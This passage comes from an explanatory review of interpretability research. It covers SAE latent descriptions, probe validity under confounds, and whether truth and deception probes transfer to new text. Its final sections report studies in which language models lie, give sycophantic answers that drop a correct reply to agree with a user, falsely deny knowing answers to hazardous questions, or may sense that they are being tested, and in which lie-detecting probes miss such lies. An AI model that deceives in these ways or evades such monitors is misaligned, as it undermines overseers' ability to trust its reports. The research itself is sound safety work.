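The Obama latent's description may be accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues list the latent as potentially spurious, meaning it may separate the headlines by something unrelated to the question. The separation is unlikely to be luck, because they measured the AUC on separate test texts. Numbers may have been more common, or formatted differently, in headlines from one period. The latent may also respond strongly to strings of numbers and weakly to something else in the headlines. That weaker response would be visible in the headlines that activate the latent, but not in its top passages.

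For the ChatGPT texts, both the description and the dataset are flawed. GPT-4o's description mentions numbers, but the latent is the punctuation latent from an earlier section, which detects a difference in how the texts end. To test whether the problem was specific to SAE latents, Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary whole-layer probe for the same dataset on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile. The probe was also most active on punctuation, so any method trained on this dataset is likely to learn the same cue.

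The three AUCs of 0.99 for news topics all come from the same latent, which can't be tracking three different topics. It also has an AUC of 1.000 on a dataset that tests whether a text is short, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it separates the news stories by length. Checking whether a unit also does well on unrelated datasets is an easy way to find misleading scores like these.

The "living room" latent depends on language, even though its nearly perfect AUC and matching description make it seem the most convincing of all. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The description should therefore have been closer to "the English phrase 'living room'". Neither top passages from a mostly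 English corpus nor an AUC on English sentences can reveal the difference.

Even the remaining 0.64 is hard to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to this task. It ranked a latent for objects used in scientific experiments last, yet that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.65. Either its description is wrong or the French texts differ in some way unrelated to living rooms.

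A disagreement can also reveal wrong labels. One dataset, CoLA, asks whether English sentences are grammatical. The best latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical ones, but its AUC was only 0.76. When Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical, many had obvious mistakes, such as "He will can go". They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and took a majority vote, which disagreed with 25% of the labels. (When the dataset's creators had native speakers check it, the disagreement was 13%.)

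With label errors on that scale, even a perfect detector would have a low AUC. If a quarter of the labels in each class are wrong, a unit that detects bad grammar perfectly is active on 75% of the sentences labelled ungrammatical and 25% of the others, so its AUC is (1 + 0.75 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.75. Judged by the majority vote, the latent was only about as accurate as the original labels. However, on the sentences whose labels the vote rejected, it was right more often than a whole-layer probe trained on the original labels.

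The vote is sometimes wrong too. One of the latent's strongest supposed discoveries is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English. The latent may respond to odd phrasing as well as bad grammar, and the language models may have misclassified the sentence for the same reason.

### How much of a score comes from the pipeline?

Researchers often use the average score of a sample of descriptions to argue that one kind of SAE is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether these scores are stable enough to support such comparisons. Using SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, they varied the corpus, the random draw of passages, the explainer, and the wording of the description, one at a time. They also compared three kinds of SAE.

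To measure stability, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents is how much the same latent's score changes from run to run. If every latent gets the same score each time, the ICC is 1. If the differences between latents are no more consistent than chance, it is about 0, and estimates can come out slightly negative. The results for two of the scores were:

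| What changed between runs | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |

Some latents consistently scored higher than others across different wordings of the description when the passages stayed the same, but most of that consistency disappeared with new passages from the same corpus. The apparent differences between latents therefore seem to come mostly from which passages each one happened to get. Purity was about as unstable as simulation when the passages changed, and fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

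Together, the four choices accounted for more of the variance than the kind of SAE did, on every score and for both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the kind of SAE for less than 7%. The kind of SAE had its largest share, 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

The average score can stay stable even when individual latents' scores change from one draw to the next. If two latents score 0.9 and 0.3 on one draw and 0.3 and 0.9 on the next, the average is 0.6 both times. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora. But for every score except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. Someone who picks the "most interpretable" latents from a single run may therefore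 be picking almost at random.

A latent's score can differ across corpora for good reason, because a latent for legal language should behave differently on computer code. But scores also changed a lot between the Pile and C4, two broad collections that both include a lot of web text. The study used a single scorer and one layer per model, with 100 to 267 latents per condition, so the exact shares of variance may not hold elsewhere. It also measured only whether scores are consistent, and a consistent score could still be wrong. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning.

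### How to test a description

The easiest improvement is to sample weaker activations too. *DECODE* (2026) sorts a latent's activating passages by strength, divides them into four groups, and takes five from each. Suppose a description fits all five passages from the strongest group, then four, two and one from the weaker groups. It would look perfect if the researcher read only the top passages, but it fits only 12 of the 20. With the full sample, the researcher could say that high values indicate the concept and low values mostly don't, which is more useful than only naming the concept.

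Five passages per group are too few for precise estimates. Even if all five fit, the true share in that group could be as low as 55%. The passages should also come from several corpora, because a sample can't include kinds of text that its corpus lacks. For a unit thought to respond to French, the corpora might include French novels, legal documents and chat messages, as well as text in Spanish and Italian.

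However, as *DECODE* notes, activating passages alone don't test whether a description is specific. The researcher also needs passages that should not activate the unit, including near misses. For the "living room" latent, these could be sentences that contain "dining room", sentences in which "living" and "room" appear separately, and sentences that describe a living room without naming it. She can write these herself and change one thing at a time, which makes it easier to see what affects the activation.

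There are then two separate questions to ask, and a description can pass one test and fail the other:

| | Texts that fit the description usually activate the unit | Texts that fit the description rarely activate it |
|---|---|---|
| **Most activations fit the description** | The description is about right | It is too broad |
| **Few activations fit the description** | It is too narrow, or covers one of several things the unit responds to | It is wrong |

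"German words for beauty" would be too narrow a description of neuron 70M.L1.N111. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a latent whose description was too broad. Neuronpedia described it as responding to "coding syntax" and web development or programming instructions. They had a language model write a text to fit that description, and the result, advice on HTML, gave an activation of zero. A text about Dart, a less common programming language, gave an activation of 136, well above the highest value of 81 that they list for the latent. The original description may well have fitted the top passages, since Dart is a programming language, but most code would not activate the latent.

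This kind of mistake seems to be common. He and colleagues tested latents in two layers of each of three models. Texts written from Neuronpedia's default descriptions activated the latent only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on the model and layer. With descriptions by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the range was 19% to 56%. With descriptions by their own explainer, which they trained on whether such texts activated the latent, it was 27% to 58%. These figures may slightly understate how accurate the descriptions are, because a text can fit a description and still leave out the word that activates the latent.

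Looking for even stronger activations doesn't solve the problem. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write texts that match a given direction as closely as possible. With eight attempts per latent, its texts activated 89% of SAE latents, and for about 30% they exceeded the highest activation found in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. Such texts show that something can activate a latent, which a description alone can't show.

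Generated texts were a worse basis for descriptions than ordinary passages from the corpus. When an explainer worked from generated texts, its descriptions covered only 38% of the new passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% when it worked from corpus passages. The descriptions were too narrow, although they were also less likely to include passages that didn't activate the latent. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the generated texts, but choosing the most varied ones didn't close it.

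## Is the probe reading the concept or something correlated with it?

A probe can have an AUC of 1 and still respond to something other than the concept, like the earlier probe for French whose score also rose when a text was about France. Klein describes the problem with two scores. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. Two probes then compute

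s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN

where α is between 0 and 1. Both have an AUC of 1, but only s₂ changes if someone rewrites the comments about the food. Food is a nuisance here, meaning a property that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it.

When the target and the nuisance usually agree, a much worse probe can also have a high AUC. Suppose half the reviews praise the service and half criticize it, and the opinion of the food matches the opinion of the service in 90% of each half. Each pair ranked has one review from each half. With α = 1.5, s₂ misranks a pair only when the review that praises the service criticizes the food and the other review does the reverse. This happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs, so the AUC is 0.99. Even a probe that computes only N has an AUC of 0.90. If service and food were unrelated in the test set, these two AUCs would be 0.75 and 0.50.

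### Construct validity

Psychologists face the same problem when they test properties that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the idea of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this idea to computational systems.

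Convergent evidence for a maths test is that its scores agree with other measures of mathematical ability. Discriminant evidence is that the test doesn't also measure something else, such as reading ability. Good readers may well be better at maths, so a correlation between the test and reading ability isn't necessarily a flaw. But among pupils who are equally good at maths, the better readers shouldn't score higher. If they do, the questions may be too wordy.

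A probe's AUC is convergent evidence, because it measures how well the probe's scores agree with the labels. To get discriminant evidence, a researcher has to hold the target concept fixed, vary a feature correlated with it, and check whether the probe's score changes.

### Changing only the nuisance

Klein did this for four pairs of target and nuisance, using text edits meant to change only the nuisance:

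| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Example or method of editing | Edits used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Good or bad service | Good or bad food | People rewrote the comments on food | 86 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names | 1,451 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | "doesn't work" became "fails" | 834 |
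| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | "Would recommend" became "I would recommend" | 736 |

Klein took activations from seven layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged them over each text's tokens, and trained three families of linear probe. The first used the difference between the class means as its direction, the second was logistic regression with various penalty strengths, and the third was partial least squares, which builds a score from a few directions that vary with the label. This gave 70 probes for each pair and model. Klein also trained another 35 nuisance-erased probes for each pair and model by removing from the activations the directions that separate the nuisance's two values within each class, then running logistic regression.

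The training sets had 2,000 texts each, and the nuisance agreed with the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. Klein then measured each probe's sensitivity to the nuisance:

sensitivity = (average change in score when only N changes) / (difference between the average scores of the two target classes)

For s₂, the sensitivity is α. A sensitivity of 1 would mean that changing the food moves the "service" score as much as changing the service does.

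Any rewording might move a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between the classes.

The table below gives the results for 90% agreement. It includes only ordinary probes statistically equivalent to the best one, meaning the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUC lay within 0.01 of zero.

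| Target / nuisance | Best AUC (Qwen / Gemma) | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.966 / 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Opinion / negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Opinion / first person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Rewriting only the comments on food moved one Qwen probe's service score 83% of the way from one class to the other. On the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes had equivalent AUC, but some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others.

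A researcher couldn't have used AUC to pick the less sensitive probes. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models. Checking that a probe responds to the target wouldn't have helped either. On restaurant reviews, all the near-best probes responded strongly when someone rewrote the comments on service (0.84 to 1.19), whether or not they also responded to food.

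Klein used two language models, not people, to choose which edits to keep, and the models' verdicts often differed. Two other models checked a sample of the accepted edits and flagged 12% to 22% of the negation edits in it for changing the opinion or a fact, or for breaking the text. The restaurant results rest on only 86 edits, and their exact sensitivities depend on which edits Klein includes, though the ranking of the probes hardly changes. Klein tested neither SAE latents nor non-linear probes.

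### Why probes pick up a nuisance

The main cause was the training data. In ordinary Amazon reviews, the first person is about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is much more common in negative ones (64% and 30%). Yet when Klein made each nuisance agree with the label in 90% of the training texts, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 to the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 to negation. A probe can therefore pick up a cue that has no natural connection to the concept. If all the French texts in a dataset came from one website, for example, a probe for French might respond to that site's formatting.

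Probes can use a cue correlated with the concept even when the cue doesn't make them more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between the boundary and the nearest training texts. Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards the same solution when a boundary can separate the training texts perfectly.

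For example, suppose that the first coordinate of an activation depends only on whether a text is French, and the second only on whether it is about France:

| Training text | Activation | Distance from boundary, first coordinate only | Distance, both coordinates equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, about France | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| French, about something else | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| English, about something else | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
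| English, about France | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |

The first coordinate separates the languages perfectly, but the classifier uses both coordinates because that gives a wider margin. A new French text with the activation (1, −1) would therefore lie on the boundary. The classifier relies partly on topic because the topic predicts the language among the texts that are hardest to classify, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Kumar and his co-authors proved that this condition is enough for a classifier to use a correlated feature.

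The obvious remedy is decorrelated training, with equal numbers of all four combinations of target and nuisance. In Klein's study, this removed most of the systematic effect. Near-best probes had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both Amazon pairs. On restaurant reviews, the range was 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen and −0.10 to 0.08 for Gemma. But these sensitivities are averages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. A typical Qwen probe had a sensitivity of 0.07 on the restaurant reviews, but its average change, ignoring direction, was 0.25.

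Some sensitivity can remain because the model's own directions for the two properties overlap. For service and food, the cosine of the angle between the directions was between 0.65 and 0.83, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose that improving the service adds (1, 0) to the activation and improving the food adds (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. If service and food quality are uncorrelated in the data, the difference between the class means for service is (1, 0). The output of a probe with these weights rises by 1 when the service improves, but also by 0.6 when the food improves. With the weights (0.8, −0.6), the output rises by 0.8 for better service and doesn't change for better food, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. A linear probe can therefore ignore a nuisance concept whose direction overlaps with the target's, but it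 then responds less strongly to the target.

But training may not find such a probe if the activations are noisy. In a simulation with decorrelated training, Klein increased the overlap between the two directions. The ordinary probes' sensitivity rose by more than 0.8, while their AUC changed by at most 0.03.

### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Researchers can't always retrain on balanced data, because some combinations may be too rare. They may still have enough of these examples to compare probes. Kumar and his co-authors suggested a "spuriousness score" based on accuracy where the usual correlation breaks:

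spuriousness = |1 − (probe's accuracy) / (clean probe's accuracy)|

The clean probe is trained on texts that all have the same nuisance value. Both accuracies are measured on texts where the target and nuisance disagree. If the probe is right on 60% of these texts and the clean probe on 90%, the score is 0.33.

Klein tried a similar idea, choosing the probe with the highest AUC on development texts where the target and nuisance disagree. The table gives the sensitivity of the chosen probe after training with 90% agreement:

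| Target / nuisance | Chosen by ordinary AUC (Qwen / Gemma) | Chosen by AUC on disagreeing texts | Same, with nuisance-erased probes as candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Opinion / negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Opinion / first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

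Ordinary AUC fell by at most 0.012 on average, or 0.007 when the nuisance-erased probes were available. This method needs labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. It shouldn't replace ordinary AUC, because a probe that computes −N would also rank the disagreeing texts perfectly while ignoring the target.

Testing probes on the disagreeing texts can reveal serious failures. Klein also trained probes for toxic comments on data in which toxicity usually went with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The best probes had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.94 on test data with the same correlation, but the near-best probes had AUCs between 0.29 and 0.43 on the disagreeing comments. The near-best probes tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that didn't mention them.

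When the probe is a single unit, there are no weights to retrain. A researcher can instead search for the unit on texts with equal numbers of all four combinations of food and service, so that a unit for food predicts service no better than chance.

She can also reverse the problem and predict the activation from the labels. This is the idea behind the encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability*, which reconstructs activations from several known features of the input at once. In its simplest form, with directions a and b and a constant c, this would be

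h ≈ aT + bN + c

The researcher can then measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes without T or without N. In text and speech models, this approach showed that syntax and word choice each contributed something the other did not. However, the approach describes the layer and doesn't identify which of these features a particular probe uses.

### Nuisances that nobody labelled

All these remedies require the researcher to think of the nuisance variable first. Few people would have thought to balance a dataset for final punctuation before finding the punctuation latent.

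Even the wording of the prompts can confound a probe. Some researchers look for a direction that tracks whether a model is being tested by taking its average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting its average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six versions of each kind of framing and put all 36 combinations around the same tasks. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings.

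Other researchers had used such directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and reached opposite conclusions. In four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the correlation between the score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Four models are very few for a correlation, but two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

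In the usual test set, the "testing" examples were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples were real requests from users, so a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also built directions that carried no information about testing, by randomly swapping the labels within pairs of contrasting prompts. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Models may still represent being tested, but the published scores are weak evidence for it.

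In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) looked for nuisances without naming them in advance. They used ResNet-50, the photograph classifier that Alain and Bengio had probed. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained an ordinary probe and collected its false positives, such as images without a horse that the horse probe labelled as horses. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without the object.

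The second probe was trained on data without horses, then tested on detecting them. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and his co-authors conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Their probe for cars, for example, also responded to roads and vegetation.

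This may overstate the problem. A cow that the probe mistakes for a horse has legs and fur, which are part of how a horse looks, not just its usual surroundings. Each ordinary probe was also trained on only 50 positive and 50 negative images, so it could easily pick up accidental cues. Still, examining a probe's false positives is an easy way to find nuisances, and it works as well for text as for images.

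### Separating several known concepts

A researcher can also label several concepts on the same texts and test whether each probe or unit responds only to its own concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could then control how strongly two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated in the training data. They tested probes and several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

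The correlation between the probes' scores and the correct labels stayed steady until the correlation between the two concepts in training reached about 0.5, and then fell. This seems more reassuring than Klein's results, where near-best Qwen probes for service had sensitivities to food of 0.15 to 0.54, even though Klein's 70% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4.

The two measures differ, however. If T and N are unrelated and equally variable in the test data, the correlation between s₂ and T is

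r = 1 / √(1 + α²)

With α = 0.3, this is still 0.96. A score can thus track its own concept closely while depending noticeably on another one.

Mueller and colleagues also scored the specificity of the SAE latents in two ways. The first score is 1 if a latent helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. The second is 1 if a single latent carries all the useful information about a concept and 0 if the information is spread evenly over every latent. The first score was high and the second low, so most latents were specific to one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Adding latents to a probe generally stopped helping after about ten.

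This supports single units more than it supports the idea that each concept has one unit. But the sentences came from a simple artificial grammar and had only four labelled concepts, so a latent that looked specific might respond to many other things in ordinary text. When Mueller and colleagues changed the best latent for one concept inside the model, they often affected other concepts too.

### When the model itself mixes two concepts

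A probe that responds to a nuisance as well as its target concept, which we have so far counted as an error, may be describing the model correctly if the model itself does not fully distinguish the two.

Logical validity and plausibility are a good example. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is absurd. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided that canines exist. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models to judge arguments of this kind. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B had the following accuracy:

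| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

The model was about 35 percentage points more accurate when plausibility pointed to the right answer. People make the same kind of mistake.

Bertolazzi and his co-authors then computed a direction in the activations for each of the two concepts. For validity, they subtracted the average activation on arguments the model called invalid from the average on those it called valid. For plausibility, they did the same with statements it called false and true. In two models, the cosine between the two directions was roughly 0.5 to 0.64, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 between validity and two control concepts. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, plausibility tended to affect the answers more when the cosine was higher.

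Some of this overlap could have arisen because they used the model's verdicts instead of the correct answers. Based on the accuracies above, about 70% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid. The data for the validity direction therefore contained the sort of correlation that misled Klein's probes.

This can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the effect of plausibility on the verdicts without significantly changing the overlap. The two directions might also overlap because both partly track the model's approval of a statement, whether it is about to answer "valid" or "true". The two control concepts, harmlessness and whether one term is broader than another, don't rule this out. But adding the plausibility direction to the activations changed the models' verdicts on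 validity, so the overlap isn't just a product of how the researchers measured it.

Whether a probe's response to plausibility is an error depends on what the probe is for. If it is meant to check arguments, its score should track validity alone, so it should be trained on the correct answers, with plausibility balanced across valid and invalid arguments. But that probe could mislead someone who wants to know which arguments the model treats as valid, because it might correctly rate an absurd argument as valid just before the model calls it invalid. For that purpose, the score needs to reproduce the model's mistakes.

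To find out where a probe's sensitivity comes from, a researcher can retrain the probe on decorrelated data and also test whether the nuisance changes the model's own answers:

| | The model's answers ignore the nuisance | The model's answers also shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity disappears after decorrelated training** | The probe picked up the nuisance from its training data | The layer allows a purer score than the model's answers reflect |
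| **Sensitivity remains** | The two concepts overlap in this layer, but the model can still tell them apart | The probe may be tracking the model's own mixed concept |

Klein's restaurant probes could belong in either cell of the bottom row. Some Qwen probes for service still responded to food after decorrelated training, but Klein did not test whether food also changes Qwen's own ratings of the service. If Qwen rates the same waiter higher when the soup is better, some of the remaining sensitivity to food may come from the model rather than the probe.

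## Does a probe for truth or deception still work on new kinds of text?

Balancing a dataset removes only the cues a researcher has thought of. To find others, the researcher can train a probe on one dataset and test it, without retraining, on another that differs in topic, format or wording. An accidental cue in the first dataset will often be missing from the second or be linked to the opposite label. Researchers have run many of these transfer tests on probes for truth and deception, because a lie detector is of little use if it works only on lies like those in its training data.

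### How a transfer test works

Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities is 98% accurate on new statements about cities and 75% accurate on statements about chemical elements. To judge the 75%, the researcher needs to know how accurate a probe trained on statements about elements would be. If that probe reaches 95%, the layer being probed contains information that the first probe missed. If it reaches only 76%, the first probe transferred almost perfectly, and truth is harder to read from that layer when the statements are about elements.

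She should also check how well a classifier could transfer using the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probe with a classifier that learns from the words of the first dataset, without activations, and then labels the second.

A probe can also rank statements backwards. An AUC of 0.2 means that it usually ranks false statements above true ones. The researcher can't reverse the probe's sign, as she could in a search for units, because the training data have already fixed it.

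Even when a probe still generally ranks lies above honest answers on new kinds of text, its cut-off may miss them. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a probe for Llama-3.3-70B on statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction, then tested it on cases where the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The AUC was 0.936, but with a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught none of the 139 lies.

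### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They concluded that large enough models represent the truth of such statements linearly. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, their probes mostly transferred much better than a baseline that used only the wording.

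The clearest exception involved numbers. A classifier that learned only the wording of "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers come first in true statements. Marks and Tegmark's probe failed in much the same way with Llama-2-13B, getting only 7% of the "smaller than" statements right, but it got 55% right with Llama-2-70B.

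Negation caused similar failures. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, trained small neural networks on late layers of LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements about topics such as animals, companies and inventions. The probes did well on topics outside their training data, but five of six did worse than chance on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and several hundred negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on negated scientific facts was still poor.

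A probe could fail like this if it detected only whether two things belong together:

| Statement | True? | Do the places belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Spain | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | No |

It would be right about both ordinary statements and wrong about both negated ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in early layers. Probes trained on ordinary statements were almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way transferred well to negated statements. A perfect score on held-out text therefore doesn't identify the layer where the model has computed whether a statement is true.

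The largest early comparison was more encouraging. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) covers about 1,500 linear probes for Llama-2-13B-chat, from eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The datasets include plain facts, exam questions and claims about the sentiment of a review. The measure was

recovered accuracy = (accuracy of the transferred probe) / (accuracy of the best probe trained on the target)

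In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy on other datasets, and the best recovered 92.8%.

However, recovered accuracy includes what guessing alone would achieve. If the best probe for a yes-or-no dataset is 62% accurate, a coin toss, which is 50% accurate, recovers 81% of that. In the example about chemical elements, the transferred probe recovers 75/95, or 79%, of the accuracy, but only (75 − 50) / (95 − 50), or 56%, of the improvement over guessing. A reader raised a similar objection, and the author replied that the target accuracies had looked sensible but weren't in the report.

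Probes may also detect how likely a statement is to appear in text, since true statements are often likely. Marks suggested a good test for this in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*. A model can assign a higher probability to a false statement such as "The city of Beijing is not in China" than to a true one about a random pair of places. In Llama-2-70B, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 and −0.89 for two sets of negated statements. Truth probes still often transferred to these statements, so they must detect something besides likelihood.

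### Why a probe can fail even if a general direction exists

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. But these probes failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Yet a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

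To see how this can happen, suppose that activations have two coordinates:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |
| Dataset B | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) |

A probe trained on A by difference of means has weights proportional to (1, 3). It gives true statements in B a score of 1 − 9 = −8 and false ones a score of 8, so its AUC on B is 0. Training on both datasets cancels out the second coordinate, and the resulting weights (1, 0) separate true from false in both. These weights would also have worked on A, but training on A alone doesn't produce them because the second coordinate also separates true from false there.

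Ying and colleagues found that a probe's similarity to one trained on the target texts predicts almost perfectly how well it transfers to them (R² = 0.98). Their similarity measure gives more weight to directions along which the target activations vary more, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts. This makes the result less surprising, since the probe trained on the target texts is nearly always right about them and any probe that agrees with it must also do well.

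A transfer test needs a kind of text that the probe wasn't trained on, so success after training on every dataset doesn't count as one. Al Zami and colleagues tested transfer across six datasets, five of which contain different kinds of lie. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and six of the 30 transfers were worse than chance. When they trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, the average rose to 0.850, so varied training data helped, but the probes still did worse on new kinds of lie than on familiar ones.

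### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a model's activations predict, before it writes anything, whether its answer will be correct. They ran six models on trivia questions, saved the activation at the last token of each question, and graded the answers. The probe's direction was the average activation before correct answers minus the average before wrong ones. They compared it with a classifier that had only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model, trained on the same trivia questions:

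| Test questions | AUC of the probe (six models) | AUC of the text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

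For five of the six models, the text classifier was better on new trivia questions, so a held-out test alone would have suggested that the activations added nothing. The activations' advantage appeared only when the kind of question changed.

Probes trained on trivia questions failed mainly on word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Training on more trivia didn't help, but probes trained on word problems did reasonably well on new ones. The activations therefore hold some information about whether the model succeeds on these problems, though not along the direction learned from trivia.

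It is less clear what the trivia direction tracks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that it reflects confidence, because models' scores tended to be very low when they replied "I don't know". Among one model's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The direction could therefore partly track how famous the subject is, which would help with questions about people and cities but not with math word problems.

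### Falsehoods, errors and lies

Anyone can look up whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Whether a model that claims it is Sydney is lying depends on what the model believes:

| | The model believes the statement | The model believes the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement is true** | Honest and correct | A lie on some definitions |
| **The statement is false** | An error | A lie |

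Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it is false. Al Zami and colleagues require only that the model believes it is false. Truth labels don't distinguish lies from errors, so a probe that matched the labels perfectly would flag both. A probe that tracked the model's beliefs wouldn't flag the errors, so it would score lower against those labels.

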